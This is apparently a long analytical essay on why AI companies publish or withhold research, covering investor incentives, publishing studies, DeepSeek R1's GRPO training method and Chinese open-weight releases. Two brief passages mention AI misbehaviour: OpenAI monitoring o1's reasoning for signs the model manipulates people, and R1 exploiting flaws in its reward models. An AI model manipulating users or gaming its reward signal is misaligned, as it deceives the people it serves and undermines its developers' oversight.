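In early 2024 Albergotti called Meta the "lone outlier" among the big AI companies because it published its research and let almost anyone use its Llama models. Later that year Meta described Llama 3 in a long, detailed paper. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it again let developers download the weights but did not publish a comparable paper.

That July Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an open letter that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly, because very powerful AI would raise new safety concerns. On a call with investors the same day, he added that some models were becoming too large for most people to run, so releasing them might mainly help competitors. He also said that Meta's thinking had not changed much, since it had never released everything, and that it would keep sharing leading models.

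Zuckerberg gave the same two reasons that OpenAI had given in 2023. He was talking about future releases of weights, so his remarks do not explain the missing Llama 4 report. He did, however, tell shareholders that he would consider what competitors might gain. He may have expected them to approve, but he did not need their permission because he controls most of the votes at Meta.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

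In late 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on jobs AI might replace. Four anonymous sources said that at least two members of the team had left in frustration, according to Landymore's *Closed Book*. Insiders also told WIRED that OpenAI preferred to promote positive results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. One example was a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI denied the accusation.

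One of the two was Tom Cunningham, an economist who sent his colleagues a critical parting message. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that he then joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, confirms that he worked on OpenAI's economic research team and helped write a study of how people use ChatGPT, but it does not give a reason for his departure. OpenAI published some of the team's work, so the dispute is about which findings it held back or toned down, and outsiders cannot check that without seeing the drafts.

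An earlier complaint came from Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. When he left in October 2024, he said under his own name that it had become hard for him to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. OpenAI disbanded his team, which had prepared for the arrival of very capable AI, and moved its economic researchers under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, as Fortune (2024) reported. The move came about a year before the WIRED story. It does not show that the economists' new managers censored them, but Brundage's complaint makes the later one more believable.

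If OpenAI did hold back findings on job losses, it may have been trying to avoid new laws or public anger, much as Google had in 2020. Voters and regulators are more likely than investors to be alarmed by such findings. Pressure from investors is also a possible explanation, and eWeek noted that OpenAI had by then secured multibillion-dollar partnerships. But investors might welcome evidence that AI can do the work of paid employees, since businesses would pay a great deal for AI that could. Fear of copying can't explain this case, because figures on job losses wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

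In June 2026, OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange (OpenAI, 2026), which supports outside studies of AI's economic effects. By August it had named the first group of researchers. Outsiders have less reason than employees to protect the company, so the programme could produce unwelcome findings. It is a partial remedy because participants have to be selected and the programme does not settle what OpenAI's own economists may publish.

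### What companies tell shareholders

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose the main risks to its business, and buyers can sue if it misleads them. Its filings should therefore be a useful place to look for a link between secrecy and investors, although lawyers write much of this material defensively and repeat the same warnings each year.

Alphabet has long warned in its annual reports that outsiders or employees could expose its trade secrets and that it could lose a competitive advantage as a result. It was already giving this warning when Google published the transformer in 2017. A company can give such a warning and still publish some of its best ideas, so the warning is poor evidence of a strict publication policy. A change in the wording around the time a company tightened its rules would be more informative.

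Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes who could overrule its managers. A company set up by the founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of the directors. Strategic business partners hold most of the non-voting shares. Outside investors therefore could not force Anthropic to change what it publishes.

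Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some protection if they publish safety research that also helps a competitor. The directors could just as well cite the company's mission to justify keeping a dangerous method secret.

Mowshowitz found that the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is to have AI improve AI. Secrecy also follows fairly naturally from this plan, because shareholders who bought on that basis would be surprised to see Anthropic publish the methods, and its managers presumably know this.

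### The stated motives side by side

A company's explanation for withholding research depends largely on what it withheld. Companies that hold back methods or models usually cite competitors, sometimes together with safety. When the findings are merely embarrassing, companies are more likely to cite their reputation or deny suppressing them.

| Case | Motive | Who described it | Company's response | Mention of investors |
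|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's "sensitive topics" review, 2020 | Ethical, reputational, regulatory and legal risk | Internal pages; named and anonymous staff | Declined to comment; Dean separately promised a better review process | None |
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | Competition and safety | OpenAI, in the report | The report is its own explanation | None |
| Dean's instruction to Google staff, 2023 | Competition | Dean, in a second-hand account | None in that account | None |
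| Anthropic's capability findings, 2024 | Competition | Anthropic, to a journalist | The policy is its own statement | None |
| Google DeepMind's rules, 2025 | Competition; avoiding bad comparisons and hostility | Seven current and former researchers | Acknowledged a change; said it still shares a lot | Only as background |
| Meta's open releases, 2025 | Safety and competition | Zuckerberg | Said its thinking had not changed much | He was speaking to them, but did not cite them as a reason |
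| OpenAI's economic research, 2025 | Avoiding negative findings, according to critics | Anonymous sources; Cunningham's parting message | Denied it | Only in eWeek's remark about partnerships |

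## The argument that publishing serves companies and their investors

Investors in an AI lab have trouble assessing what they own, because the lab's main assets are its researchers and their knowledge, and its accounts show little of either. A published paper lets outsiders judge some of that knowledge and can also attract recruits, customers and free help. Some people therefore think investors who want a return have good reason to encourage publication.

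People who make this argument can accept that rivals read the papers. In the earlier formula, B − pL, a company gains from publishing whenever the benefit, B, exceeds the profit it can expect to lose, pL. They claim that B is often large, that pL is small for many good papers, and that investors increase B by rewarding evidence of good research. A company that never publishes has to persuade investors that it has a breakthrough to hide.

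### Five reasons to publish

*Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies of company publishing and found five broad incentives. Companies publish to gain access to outside knowledge (discussed in 35.4% of the studies), to attract and keep researchers (33.5%), to build a reputation (26.8%), to support their intellectual property (20.7%) and to help sell products (17.1%). The percentages show how often researchers have written about an incentive, which may not reflect how much companies care about it. Of the 164 studies, 69 give no reason why companies publish.

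Sharing research helps companies gain outside knowledge, partly because academics tend to share early findings with company scientists who do the same and may withhold them from those who don't. A company can also get others to work on its problems at their own expense. After the weights of Meta's first Llama model began circulating in 2023, volunteers soon got it running on ordinary laptops, and Meta was free to use what they learned.

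Researchers want to publish because papers earn them recognition and help them get their next job. Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research* examines how this affects the American AI industry, using 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications. Companies that tried harder to recruit AI specialists published more AI papers, mainly in the fields where they were hiring, but they tended to publish the work with less commercial value. If a company can attract recruits with that work, the need to recruit leads it to publish more papers without necessarily revealing the methods its rivals most want.

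Publishing can also build a company's reputation. DeepMind made its name with AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and with AlphaFold. It described both in peer-reviewed scientific journals, which gave the work more credibility than a press release could. Neither system was the company's main commercial product.

In medicine, papers help sell products fairly directly, because doctors read journals before they prescribe a new drug. In AI, *Publishing to Coordinate* (Jiao, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) found a less direct benefit that comes through a company's suppliers. A supplier may hesitate to invest in AI if its biggest customer might soon lose interest in it, and regularly publishing AI papers suggests that the customer is committed. Among large listed American companies from 2014 to 2019, an increase of one standard deviation in a company's AI papers was associated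 with 7.1% more AI staff at its suppliers the next year. This increase in suppliers' AI staff in turn predicted higher sales for the company.

Jiao and her co-authors found no such link with AI hiring at competitors, which is mildly reassuring for a company worried about helping its rivals. They acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. Few companies in their data were building leading models, and all of the data predate ChatGPT.

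The companies that published more about AI also filed more patents, so they apparently used papers for some inventions and patents for others. Publishing can also protect a company's right to use its own ideas. Patent offices accept only new inventions, so a company that publishes an idea stops others from patenting it. Merck did this in 1994, when it released data on human genes that it might need for its own drugs. An AI lab could do the same with a training method. Rotolo and colleagues found that researchers have tested this incentive less than any of the others. It is probably weak in AI because a rival's patent would be hard to enforce.

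### Papers as evidence for investors

In their review, Rotolo and colleagues count investors among five audiences for company research, along with academia, industry, users and public institutions. They use "investors" broadly, to include foundations and public research funders as well as venture capitalists and shareholders. They say a paper shows investors that the company can produce knowledge that may have commercial value. They cite evidence that publishing raises a company's market value, and that for a small company it can be a cheaper way than patenting to attract investors' attention.

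Much of this evidence comes from drugs, biotechnology and chemicals. Of the 72 studies that examined individual companies, 49 covered a single industry, and few looked at small companies. Researchers have also tended to study each incentive separately, so it is unclear how much investors add to the incentive to publish when a company would publish anyway to please its staff.

Papers may also impress investors less than they used to, since Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found that the market value of each article had fallen.

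### What companies did when analysts stopped following them

In August 2008, an investor asked the head of Aastrom Biosciences, a small American biotechnology company, why the company was so quiet when its share price needed help. He replied that only solid clinical data that would stand up to peer review would attract the investors it wanted. Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim (2023) recount this exchange in *Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure* and test whether companies in general publish for the benefit of investors.

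The study looked at listed companies that lost analyst coverage. Brokers employ analysts who study these companies and write reports for investors. When two brokers merge, or one closes, some analyst jobs are cut, and companies lose coverage for reasons unrelated to their own research. Investors then know less about those companies. If managers use papers to inform investors, the companies should start to publish more.

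Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim examined 43 mergers and closures between 2000 and 2010, which affected 760 American companies. All were listed, held at least one patent and had reported some research spending. The researchers counted each company's papers for three years before the event and three years after it, and applied a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group hit by an event with the change in a similar group that was not:

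Effect = change in affected companies − change in unaffected companies

The subtraction removes anything that led all companies to publish more, such as the launch of new journals.

The affected companies lost about one analyst each, from an average of 16. Their output of papers then rose by 12.6% relative to the other companies, or by 10.5% after controlling for size, age, research spending, profitability, debt, competition and several other differences. The median affected company had published 11 papers in the year before the event, so the increase amounts to roughly one extra paper a year.

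The affected companies were much larger than the others and started with almost four times as many analysts, so their publications might have followed a different trend anyway. But the two groups' publications had followed similar trends in the three years before the event. When the researchers compared affected companies only with similar unaffected ones, the estimated increase was larger, at about 16%.

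Most of the rise in publishing came between the year before the event and the year after it, and the rise lasted. Research spending, patents and the hiring of scientists did not change, so the companies were probably publishing findings they would otherwise have withheld. The older studies of corporate science could not show this. The companies also did not issue more earnings forecasts, which are a more usual way to keep investors informed.

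Companies could also have published more because they were under less pressure from investors. Critics accuse analysts of pushing managers to meet short-term targets, so losing an analyst might relieve that pressure. Baruffaldi and colleagues reject this explanation because relief from pressure should have led to more research, and research did not increase. The differences between companies are more persuasive evidence against it. Companies that had trouble raising money increased their papers by up to 23.5%, while those with easier access to money showed no clear change. The response was also stronger where managers had more reason to worry about the current share price.

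A manager who needs a high share price this year may publish more, because investors tend to assume the worst when they hear nothing. This counts against the argument that impatient investors discourage publication.

The effect almost vanished, however, among companies with more to lose from publishing. The researchers used a company's number of patents relative to its research spending as a proxy for how well it could protect its discoveries. After losing an analyst, companies with many patents published up to 23% more papers, while those with few published 1.6% more, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Frontier labs probably resemble the companies with few patents, because patents protect AI methods poorly.

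Another of the study's measures suggests the opposite for labs in California. After losing an analyst, companies published about 16% more in American states that don't enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. Companies in states that enforce them hardly responded. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce them. Rivals there can hire the inventor anyway, so a paper gives away less.

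Investors seem to notice papers a little. In months when a company published one standard deviation more than usual, Google searches for its stock symbol rose by about 1%, and news searches on Bloomberg terminals, which professional investors use, rose by 2.8%. These are correlations, and the company may have had other good news in the same months.

The study can't show how a frontier lab responds when its investors demand higher returns. It covered listed companies that investors were in danger of overlooking, whereas OpenAI already has investors' attention. A private lab can also brief its backers confidentially, which a listed company generally can't do. Because the researchers counted papers, a company in their data could publish one more each year and still hide the method it most wanted to keep secret.

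### What freedom to publish is worth to researchers

Investors could also favour publication because it keeps wages down. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists who were looking for permanent jobs after their first years of research, and focused on 66 who had multiple offers (166 offers in total).

The best scientists tend to get offers that are better in every way, so across the sample, jobs that allowed publishing paid about as much as jobs that didn't. But when Stern compared multiple offers to the same person, the jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less. The average offer was a little over $60,000, so a biologist who took one of those jobs gave up roughly $15,000 a year.

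The evidence behind this figure is thin. More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, and only 123 had usable salary data, so the comparison depends on perhaps a dozen restrictive jobs. When Stern left out university positions, the gap narrowed and became only marginally significant. But the basic idea has some support elsewhere. According to *The Price of Silence* (2011), more able and better-trained scientists, the people AI labs compete for, want more money to give up publishing. Scientists who see papers mainly as a way to get a better job will give it up for less.

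If AI researchers felt about publishing as Stern's biologists did, secrecy would cost shareholders money. However, some labs now offer researchers stock that could make them rich. Researchers who are already millionaires, or expect to be, may not mind much if they can't publish a few of their papers.

Recent departures from Google DeepMind seem at first to show the effect Stern found, on a much larger scale. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki, the data firm that had linked the lab's declining appeal to its tighter publication rules. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Its share of such hires by major AI labs across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26.

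If researchers had left mainly to publish, they would probably have gone to places that would let them. Yet the largest share of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25%, went to Anthropic, which holds back its capability findings. Another 21% went to Meta, which had become more selective about publishing, and 14% went to OpenAI. Safety researchers may well be able to publish more at Anthropic, but they probably did not make up most of the group that went there.

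Current and former employees gave Nolan several other reasons. Rivals offered a lot of cash, or stock in companies that had not yet gone public. Morale was low, and Google's position in the AI race frustrated some staff. The lab had also turned from open-ended science to improving Gemini. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and were "suddenly" asked to build products. This change would have disappointed many scientists even if DeepMind had let them publish everything.

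Zeki's ratio is also hard to interpret. A young company that doubles in size every year has few long-serving employees who might leave, so its ratio looks good regardless of its policies. Anthropic's was 22 to 1 in 2025, but its research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year, compared with 27% at DeepMind. Comparing 2023 with 2026 also does not show whether departures sped up after the rules became stricter. Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information that may omit some staff.

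Stern could compare different offers made to the same person. At DeepMind, pay, products, morale and publication rules all changed within a few years. The rules may have contributed to the departures, but Zeki's figures can't show how much.

Researchers who left to start their own companies fit the explanation better, since founders can decide what to publish. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion before it had a product.

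### Research startups without products

Investors have put about $30 billion into a dozen AI startups that have little or nothing to sell, according to GeekWire. Each is valued at more than $1 billion, and their combined valuation is about $127 billion. If investors insisted on secrecy, startups that promised to be open would struggle to raise money.

Reflection AI has attracted investors while promising open models. Two former DeepMind researchers founded the company in 2024 and worked at first on AI that writes software. In March 2025 it was valued at about $545 million, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. That October it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, and Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* presented the money as backing for leading models that would be open and "accessible to all". According to Turing Post, the company's valuation reached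 $25 billion in April 2026, when it had not yet released an open model. It released the weights of its Beam model in October 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 with a promise to publish papers, code and technical posts often. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, has published almost nothing about its research.

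| Startup | Approach to publishing | Money raised, by GeekWire's count | Valuation | Investors include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Promised open models; released its first in October 2026 | $2.1 billion | $25 billion in April 2026, before new money | Nvidia, Sequoia, Lightspeed |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Promised papers, code and technical posts | $2 billion | $12 billion | Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, AMD |
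| Safe Superintelligence | Publishes almost nothing | $3 billion | $32 billion | Nvidia, Sequoia, Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet |

Many investors appear in more than one row. GeekWire lists seven lead investors for Safe Superintelligence, and four of them also backed at least one of the other two startups. A fund probably doesn't consider secrecy essential if it invested in Reflection, or insist on papers if it invested in Safe Superintelligence.

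Safe Superintelligence's valuation, the highest of the three, is poor evidence that investors pay extra for secrecy. The valuations come from different dates, and the founders differ at least as much as the publication policies do. GeekWire concluded that investors in these startups are "pricing CVs, not products".

Those CVs depend heavily on published research. Sutskever co-wrote some of the most cited papers in the field while at a university and at Google, and Silver's reputation comes largely from AlphaGo. People who invest in a secretive startup may be relying on papers that its founders wrote for someone else. This weakens an employer's case for publishing, because its shareholders pay for the research but its researchers can take much of the reputation with them when they leave. Alphabet has bought a stake in Safe Superintelligence, so it may still benefit from Sutskever's reputation.

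Some investors can also profit from openness even if the startup earns little. Nvidia has invested in nine of the twelve startups and sells chips used to run AI models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. If thousands of companies download a free model, many of them will need Nvidia's chips to run it. A venture fund that owns only shares in the startup has no similar second source of income.

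Investors may not ask for much technical detail before they decide. One investor, quoted by GeekWire, called a Thinking Machines presentation "the most absurd pitch meeting" because Murati could not answer questions about what she was building. The company still raised $2 billion. Its promise to share research publicly may have helped it recruit, but it is hard to argue that investors were paying for the information.

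These startups also have little revenue to protect, so L is still small. OpenAI was in much the same position for its first seven years and published freely for most of them, before ChatGPT gave it a product to protect. Reflection may face a similar choice. FutureSearch expects it to have annualized sales of only about $35 million by the end of 2027, and shareholders who bought in at a $25 billion valuation may by then want it to keep its next model private.

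## Companies and universities that still publish advanced methods

Several companies that sell products still publish methods close to the best available, and some of them answer to outside investors. These publications are the main evidence against the view that investment pressure makes AI companies secretive. In the best-known example, DeepSeek published a method in January 2025 for training a kind of model that OpenAI had announced four months earlier without explaining how to make it.

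### What OpenAI kept back

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a hard maths exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing model.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed o1's reasoning ability to large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with a reward for good results. It reported that o1 kept improving as OpenAI put more computing power into this training and as the model spent longer on each problem. It did not disclose the algorithm, reward rule, training data or model size.

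OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the full text. It cited user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the full text for signs that the model was manipulating people. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison interpreted "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on o1's reasoning.

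But rivals deciding what to research could learn from OpenAI's announcement that one approach worked, how well it worked, and that more computing power would improve its results. The announcement also included several examples of the chain of thought.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason by trial and error alone. DeepSeek started from V3, a language model it had released the month before, and repeated these steps:

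1. Give the model a question whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with a numerical answer or a coding task with tests. Tell it to write out its reasoning first.
2. Have the model make 16 separate attempts.
3. Score each attempt automatically, for a correct answer and for following the required format. Nobody grades the reasoning.
4. Compare each score with the average of the 16.
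5. Adjust the model's weights so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

The comparison in step 4 uses this formula, where A is the attempt's "advantage" and r is its reward:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training pushes the model strongly towards the rare successes. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so it needs questions that it gets right only some of the time.

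DeepSeek called this group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The usual method was to train a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt would turn out. GRPO doesn't need the second model, which saves a lot of memory and computing power. DeepSeek published GRPO in early 2024, months before OpenAI released o1.

During 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check and revise its own work, although nobody had given it examples of this.

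R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek made a second model, R1, in four stages. It trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples, then applied the reinforcement learning it had used for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next it had the resulting model answer many questions, kept the correct answers, and mixed them with writing and other general tasks to make about 800,000 examples for another round of ordinary training. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, with additional models that rated answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these models only for the final 400 of 1,700 rounds, because R1 would otherwise learn to exploit their flaws.

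The finished model, R1, solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December, and the two did about equally well in programming contests. R1 was weaker on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7% for o1) and much weaker on short factual questions (30.1% against 47%).

### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek released R1's weights for anyone to use commercially, but it did not publish the training data or training code. In the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues described the data by type and quantity, for example 26,000 maths problems and 17,000 programming contest questions. A competent team could assemble a similar dataset but couldn't check what DeepSeek had used.

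Even a detailed description of a method can be misread. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the second round of supervised fine-tuning started again from V3. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, says that round started from the model produced by the first reinforcement learning stage. A team that followed the survey would train a different model.

DeepSeek disclosed some details about R1 only because of peer review. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, and R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through the process, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek said more about its data and safety testing. The supplement also gave the cost of the reasoning training for the first time, at $294,000, on top of roughly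 $6 million for V3. The $294,000 covers the main training runs and the preparation of examples, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, but not salaries or the earlier experiments on smaller models. Some critics wanted more disclosure, and *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* called for journals to require structured documentation of training data.

The missing data matters most in the dispute over whether DeepSeek trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought it had. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that V3's training data, taken from the web, contained many answers that OpenAI models had written. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the work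 suggested the method was good enough without copying.

### How long the secret lasted

Secrecy gave OpenAI about four months before DeepSeek sold a product comparable to o1 and published how to build one. OpenAI's real lead was longer, because DeepSeek had only caught up with what OpenAI was selling, which is easier than catching up with its research. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it announced o1, and in December 2024 it previewed a much stronger successor, o3.

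In the earlier formula, p was the chance that rivals would not soon have found a method anyway. For DeepSeek and o1, p looks low in hindsight. DeepSeek already had GRPO and a strong base model, and it knew from OpenAI's announcement where to look. A full paper in September 2024 might have saved DeepSeek a few weeks or months. Smaller groups would have gained far more, since few of them could have worked the method out alone, but they were less of a threat to OpenAI's profits.

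A lab can keep a method secret only until a capable rival publishes it. OpenAI could not prevent other researchers from building on DeepSeek's R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 in one way or another.

Some secrets may last longer than four months without attracting attention, because people notice a secret method only when a rival uncovers it. R1's scores show that DeepSeek found a method that worked about as well as OpenAI's on maths and programming, but not that the two methods were the same. OpenAI may still benefit from other techniques it has kept secret.

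### Moonshot's Kimi models

DeepSeek had no outside investors when it published R1. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, has raised money from venture funds and large Chinese internet companies, so its openness is harder to reconcile with the argument that pressure from investors leads companies to withhold research.

Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights ten days later. It also published a technical report and some of the software it used in training, according to a company statement carried in *Kimi K3开放日* by 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). K3 was still competitive when Moonshot released it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) noted that it came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work.

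The report covers the methods that make K3 unusual. A standard transformer compares words with one another, which takes much more computing power as a document gets longer. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) keeps a running summary of fixed size instead. A summary loses detail, so K3 also makes the full comparison in about a quarter of its layers. Outsiders could confirm this from the released files, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counted 69 KDA layers and 24 full-comparison layers. K3 also divides much of its work among 896 "experts", or sub-networks, and uses only 16 of them for each piece of text. Moonshot said that these and other improvements yielded about 2.5 times as much capability for the same computing power.

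The software included a faster program for running KDA, a system for moving data between chips, and isolated environments where models can practise tasks. Moonshot did not list training data among the releases, but it published more about the design of its current flagship model than OpenAI did about GPT-4.

Moonshot was less forthcoming about K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October. The model uses the same base model with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of subjects. The launch post on the Kimi website lists the parts of the training system that Moonshot improved, but doesn't explain how. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that the post was not a technical report. He found one section unusually frank because it explained how Moonshot had reduced the model's ability to write working cyberattacks before letting people download it.

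The weights followed in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed. At launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55 on its general index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at 53. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that no open-weight model had come so close to the top. Moonshot gave away the weights of a better model but explained less about how it was made. Companies often document an update less thoroughly than a new model, and Moonshot could still publish a full report.

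Other developers quickly put this kind of work to use. *Complex KDA* (2026), by researchers with European public funding, examines KDA's limits and extends it. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built for a South Korean government programme to develop the country's own AI. Its developers used an attention method from DeepSeek, a refinement from Alibaba's Qwen team, and the Kimi team's findings on how many attention units a model needs. Moonshot's K3 also relies partly on DeepSeek's attention method, so Moonshot benefits from its competitors' openness. It would benefit even if it published nothing, so this can't fully explain why it publishes.

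### Why Chinese companies publish

Moonshot said it released K3 to speed up the spread of advanced AI and to promote research, and that it hoped its software would help others train their next models. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, gave a more commercial explanation in an interview with the Chinese publication Waves in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared. He argued that secrecy protects a company only temporarily when technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought a company's lasting advantage was its staff, who like to see others adopt their work.

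These companies also have reasons for publishing that they mention less often. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* begins with two shocks in late 2022, when the American government restricted exports of advanced chips to China and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Chinese developers had to catch up with less computing power, and sharing methods saves each of them from repeating the others' experiments. Open weights also help a little-known company win foreign customers, who can run the model on their own computers without sending data to China. Local governments, as Lawfare described, compete for AI developers with subsidies and vouchers for computing power. This support makes it easier for a company to give its work away.

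Releasing a model openly still limits what its developer can charge. DeepSeek's licence let anyone sell access to R1, so no vendor could charge much more than the cost of renting the chips. Moonshot has been more careful with K3, letting people use it freely inside a company or in products for end users but referring anyone with other plans to its own licence. It initially charged $3 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $15 per million of output, which was not a discount price.

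Chinese companies also keep some of their best models closed. In 2025, Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights, though it released those of many smaller models. According to Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, Alibaba had an open version of its much larger Qwen3.8-Max by late 2026, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 remained closed. Alibaba thus became more open with its top models, which counts against the idea that companies only move towards secrecy.

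### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government may soon give companies another reason to publish. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Under the draft, a model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters (another word for weights).
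- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

A company would need permission to transfer such technology abroad, for example by licensing it to a foreign firm or installing an unpublished model on a foreign customer's computers. These controls would not apply to selling access over the internet.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters, but Rong concludes that only ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted, because it is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would qualify for restriction only through its ranking, but Rong finds that it would also be exempt because DeepSeek has released its weights.

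A company that wants to do business abroad could therefore avoid some paperwork by publishing. The exemption covers what is already public, so it is less clear whether it would apply at the moment of publication. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, so a company may still need approval before it releases a new model. Temporary registration rules took effect on the day of the announcement, but Moonshot still released K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks later.

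The Chinese government could also make companies more secretive, for reasons unrelated to their investors, if it limited foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

### What large American companies still publish

Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta still publish research, some of it technically advanced. Papers that explain their leading products are harder to find.

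Google DeepMind released a paper on AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the month after news of its stricter publication rules. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to a computer program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the ones that score best. The paper explained this loop well enough for outside programmers to build their own versions within weeks, although Google did not release the code. Google had used AlphaEvolve to shorten the training time of Gemini, its main AI product, by about 1%. The paper disclosed very little about how Google trains Gemini.

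A team from Meta and several universities came closer to the methods behind current products in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours finding out how a model's success rate, R, depends on the computing power, C, used in the kind of training that DeepSeek described:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the highest rate the method can reach, M is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how quickly the success rate rises. The curve serves the same purpose as OpenAI's GPT-4 formula, but the Meta team published its fitted values and its full recipe. Part of that recipe came from MiniMax, another Chinese company that publishes its methods. The experiments mostly used a small model and maths problems, so the paper doesn't show how Meta trains the models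 in its own products.

Nvidia published the most. For its Nemotron 3 models, the first of which came out in December 2025, it released weights, training software, recipes, and the data that it had the right to redistribute. These are Nvidia's best general models, but its main business doesn't depend on them, and giving them away helps it sell chips. Microsoft's 2025 report on Phi-4-reasoning is also detailed, but it describes a small model that learned from examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Microsoft's main business doesn't depend on that model either.

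### Olmo 3 and the limits of full openness

Ai2, the Seattle non-profit, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with nearly everything the companies leave out. Anyone can download the weights, the training text of about six trillion tokens, the examples used in later stages, the code, and copies of the model saved at many points during training.

This allows experiments that are not possible with R1 and K3. A researcher who suspects that Olmo 3 learned a false belief from certain websites can search the training text for it. She can then resume training from an earlier copy of the model without those pages and see whether the belief disappears. Ai2 also benefited from other developers' openness, since it based its reinforcement learning on GRPO.

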